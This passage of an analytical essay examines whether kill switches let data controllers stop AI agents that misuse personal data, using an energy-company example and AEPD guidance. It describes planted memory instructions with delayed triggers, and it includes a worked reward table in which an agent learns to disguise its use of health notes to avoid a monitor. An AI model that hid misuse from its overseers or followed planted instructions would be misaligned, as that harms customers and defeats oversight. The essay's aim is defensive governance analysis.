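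Restarting the original agent from the same memory could also bring the problem back. The AEPD warns of attackers who plant instructions in material that an agent stores, sometimes with a condition that activates them later. If such an instruction caused the disclosure, an operator who saved the agent's state so that work could resume would also save the instruction, and the agent could follow it again after the restart.

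Deleting everything at once would also be a mistake, because the company has to document the breach and the notes may be the only evidence of what the agent sent and about whom. Some customers may need that evidence for their own legal claims, and Article 18 lets them ask the controller to keep data for this purpose when it would otherwise delete the data. A sensible course is to move the notes to a store that no agent can read, use them to work out who was affected, and delete each one once nobody has a lawful need for it. This requires staff to be able to find an individual customer's notes in the agent's memory. If the agent has condensed 150 notes into a page of general advice about late payers, parts of the chemotherapy note may remain in a sentence that doesn't name anyone.

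### Removing what a model has learned

As the AEPD points out, an agent's "learning" usually doesn't involve retraining its language model, so the company's own model probably contains nothing about the 150 customers. The main risk is that outside services will keep the data they receive and train a model on it.

Stopping a trained model doesn't remove anything from it. Ordinary deletion, which works on a database with an entry for each customer, can't either, because what a model has learned is spread over many numbers, none of which belongs to one person. The European Data Protection Supervisor told regulators in 2016 that looking inside such a model wouldn't help them, and that they should examine the learning process and the data instead.

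A model can still reveal personal data, because attackers can sometimes extract parts of its training material with carefully chosen prompts. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, therefore concluded in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Authorities have to judge whether each model is anonymous by how likely someone is to obtain personal data from it. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, authorities can in some cases order the developer to delete the data set or even the whole model.

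The surest way to remove a person's data is to retrain the model without them, which is expensive for a large model. Developers can reduce the cost by dividing the training data into 20 parts, for example, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. If all of a customer's data are in one part, removing them means retraining only one of the 20 models. But the saving shrinks quickly as more people ask for their data to be removed. If 80 customers ask, and each customer's data were assigned to a part at random, the chance that a given part contains none of their data is 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%, so the developer would probably have to retrain all 20 models.

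Cheaper methods adjust the finished model to stop it from producing the data, or filter its answers. Both may protect people in practice, but the model may still contain data that it doesn't output when prompted. A controller who relies on such a method needs tests that try to extract the data, and even many failed attempts don't prove that the data are gone. It is much easier to forbid the service to train on the data in the first place.

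### What a stop teaches the agent

An agent that meets Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility learns to act as if nobody will stop it again, so stopping it won't teach it that it was using data wrongly. A controller might hope otherwise, and Motherboard's *Google Researchers Have Come Up With an AI Kill Switch* makes such an AI sound like a system that accepts correction by describing it as one that "can always be shut down, no matter what".

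Suppose a learning agent gets a reward for settling complaints but no reward once it is stopped, and knowing about customers' health helps it settle more. It can ignore the health notes, use them openly, or rewrite them in vague terms that a monitor rarely recognises.

| What the agent does | Average reward if nobody stops it | Chance of a stop | Average reward, counting stops |
|---|---|---|---|
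| Ignores the health notes | 0.80 | 0% | 0.80 |
| Uses them openly | 1.00 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Uses them in disguise | 0.95 | 10% | 0.855 |

A safely interruptible learner acts on the numbers in the first column and keeps using the notes openly. However many times the company stops it, it will open the notes again on the next complaint. A learner that takes stops into account acts on the numbers in the last column and disguises its use of the notes. Because it has learned to avoid the monitor, the company will record fewer violations. This learner would stop using the notes only if the monitor caught more than about 16% of the disguised uses.

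The first learner is easier for a controller to manage, even though it repeats its mistake, because the misuse stays visible. Langlois and Everitt saw a similar advantage in Q-learning, whose failed attempts alerted the supervisor to a flaw in the reward. But every repetition affects a real customer, so the company can't simply keep stopping the agent.

The company has to change the agent's reward or its permissions. If using health notes costs the agent 0.3 points, open use is worth 0.70 and the safely interruptible learner prefers to ignore the notes. This penalty works only if the company can recognise the misuse when it assigns the reward. If the company misses most disguised uses, the agent learns the same thing from the penalty as from the stops. Removing the agent's access to the notes doesn't require the company to recognise misuse. The agent might still guess at a customer's health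 from other records, but it can't copy a diagnosis it has never read.

An agent whose language model stays fixed could still learn something similar through its memory. The AEPD explains that agents may store past sequences of actions and use them as examples. If an agent stored "the session ended after I opened the health file", the model might avoid the file next time, or look for the same information elsewhere. The company should therefore decide what the memory records about a stop. A note explaining which use was wrong and why would be more useful than a bare record that the session ended, although the model might not follow it.

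### The other things a controller needs

#### Seeing where the data go

The employee in the example could stop the agent only because she noticed the traffic. The AEPD describes each call to an internet service as an output of the agent that the user, or even the controller, may not notice. It expects controllers to map the data flows beforehand and identify the legal role of everyone involved. *From Rights to Runtime*, a paper on privacy engineering, argues that agents need controls that make people's rights enforceable while the agent runs, rather than a new theory of privacy. The controls it proposes include records that are consistent across all the suppliers. With such records, the company could list the 80 affected customers within minutes.

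However, the records contain personal data. If every prompt passes through one language model, that model's log may combine customer information from across the company with a detailed history of what each employee did. The AEPD recommends keeping the content out of such shared logs and storing it separately for each purpose. The company can then trace what happened without building a second, larger collection of sensitive data.

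During some leaks, the controller has no obvious moment to use the kill switch. The AEPD describes attackers who ask an agent a series of harmless-looking questions and piece together confidential information from its answers. No single answer would justify stopping the agent, so the controller would have to look for patterns across many conversations. By the time a pattern appeared, the attacker might have most of the information.

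#### Acting in time

At four notes a minute, a stop five minutes after the first disclosure would have limited the total to 20 notes instead of 80. Requiring approval before the first note was sent could have prevented the disclosure entirely. The AEPD says that when an organisation automates its processing, it has to automate supervision to at least the same degree. In the example, a program could block any message to a service that isn't on an approved list, without anyone having to watch at 09:30.

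Human approval works only if the person has a real opportunity to say no. The AEPD asks whether supervisors have the authority to change the outcome, the training and information to judge it, enough time, and freedom from pressure. An employee who has 15 seconds to approve each note can barely read it, let alone consider whether a translator needs to know about a customer's chemotherapy.

#### Stopping the right thing

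The company would often do better to block one customer's data, one purpose or one outside service than to stop the whole agent. In the example, cutting off the translation service would have ended the disclosure while the agent went on answering complaints in the company's own language. Dividing memory and adjusting autonomy for each type of processing, as the AEPD advises, makes these narrower measures possible. If the agent has a single shared memory, the only safe choice may be to close all of it.

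Stopping all of an agent's work can harm the people whose data the controller wants to protect. Security under Article 32 includes keeping data available, and the AEPD lists interruption of the services an agent depends on as a threat to personal data. If the energy company's agent also arranges reconnections for customers without power, stopping it to protect their privacy could delay those reconnections. A narrower control, or staff who can take over urgent cases, would reduce this conflict.

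#### Authority over suppliers

A company that runs its agent, model and memory on its own computers can stop all of them. Most companies depend on outside suppliers, so their control rests partly on contracts. The AEPD warns that internet services often change their terms without notice, so a controller has to keep checking the terms after choosing a supplier. The supplier might, for example, remove a clause that let the controller demand deletion.

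According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, a British proposal for emergency powers to shut down data centres might not stop an application spread across several providers. The difficulty is greater for a data controller, because copies of the data still matter after the application has stopped, and a supplier can switch off a server but keep its backups.

In practice, a controller has meaningful control if it can make the supplier act. It should know whom to call, and the contract should set a deadline for the supplier and its subcontractors to stop and require the supplier to confirm deletion. A small company may have to accept a large provider's standard terms. If those terms don't give it enough control, it can send less data or choose a different provider.

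#### Putting things right afterwards

Some effects of misusing personal data remain after every copy is deleted. If the agent refused a customer a payment plan because of its note about her, deleting the note wouldn't reverse the refusal. If the agent made the decision without human involvement, and it had a legal or similarly significant effect, Article 22 generally entitles her to have a person review it, to give her view and to contest it. The company therefore needs a record of which decisions relied on the notes, and staff with the power to change those decisions.

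### Is a switch necessary?

The GDPR doesn't mention kill switches, but a controller that can't stop its own system can't meet several of its duties. If a customer validly objects to the use of her data, the company has to be able to end that use. An authority can also ban processing temporarily or permanently under Article 58(2)(f), and a company can't comply with a ban if it has no way to stop its agent.

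The ability to intervene matters more for agents than for ordinary software. The AEPD explains that the same input can lead an agent to take very different actions at different times unless the controller tightly controls everything around it. Tests before deployment are therefore a less reliable guide to the agent's later behaviour. The AEPD advises organisations to assume that failures will happen and to plan how to limit the damage. In the energy company's case, a stop at 09:50 protected 70 customers.

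Jacob Turner, a lawyer, discusses a possible "kill switch law" in a chapter on building legal rules into AI. The law would require AI systems to include a way of safely interrupting them, temporarily or permanently. This general rule for AI would ensure that the mechanism exists, but data protection law would still have to determine when a controller must use it and what must happen to the data afterwards.

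These arguments show that a controller needs some way to stop each use of personal data, but not that it needs one button for the whole agent. For example, revoking the agent's access to the customer database would end its use of those records and might cause less disruption than stopping the whole agent.

### Is it false assurance?

A kill switch may encourage a company to start processing personal data when it shouldn't, because managers think they can always turn the system off later. The AEPD distinguishes a risk, which may or may not materialise, from an effect that is certain to occur. If a company records everything an employee writes, it intrudes on her privacy from the first message. A switch can reduce the risk that the recordings will leak, but it can't make the recording proportionate or provide a lawful basis if there was none.

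The switch can also move the blame to the wrong person. If the company gives an employee a stop button and the agent discloses 80 notes before she presses it, the company may say that she reacted too slowly. The AEPD warns against this. A supervisor should have clearly defined responsibilities, but she can't make up for a controller's failure to choose and configure the agent properly. In the example, the company's main mistake was giving the agent access to the whole database at 09:00.

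Even a switch that works perfectly gives control to the company, which may not want what its customers want. Least Authority's *The Limits of Legal Control in Technical Systems* argues that the GDPR gives people legal claims against controllers but no direct power over the systems that hold their data. People depend on the controller to act and can rarely check whether it has. A customer who objects can't press the energy company's button, but the company could let her block its agents from her record immediately and have staff review the case afterwards. This would give her more control of her own, though she would still have to trust that the block worked.

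These objections are strong when a company has a kill switch and little else, but weaker when it also has narrow permissions, a searchable memory and enforceable contracts, because the switch's limits then matter less. The AEPD criticises controllers who pile up safeguards without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre". Controllers should have the same evidence for a kill switch.

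A controller could gather this evidence by adding 20 fictional customers to its database before a test, each with a detail that appears nowhere else. Staff would let the agent work on these records and send some of them to a cooperating supplier, then stop it without warning. Over the following days, they would search for the details in the agent's memory, the logs, the backups and the supplier's systems, and measure how long each copy took to disappear. The test would miss copies that nobody thought to look for, and a model might have learned details that don't show up in its answers. But the controller would learn how many of the 20 people it could protect after pressing the button.
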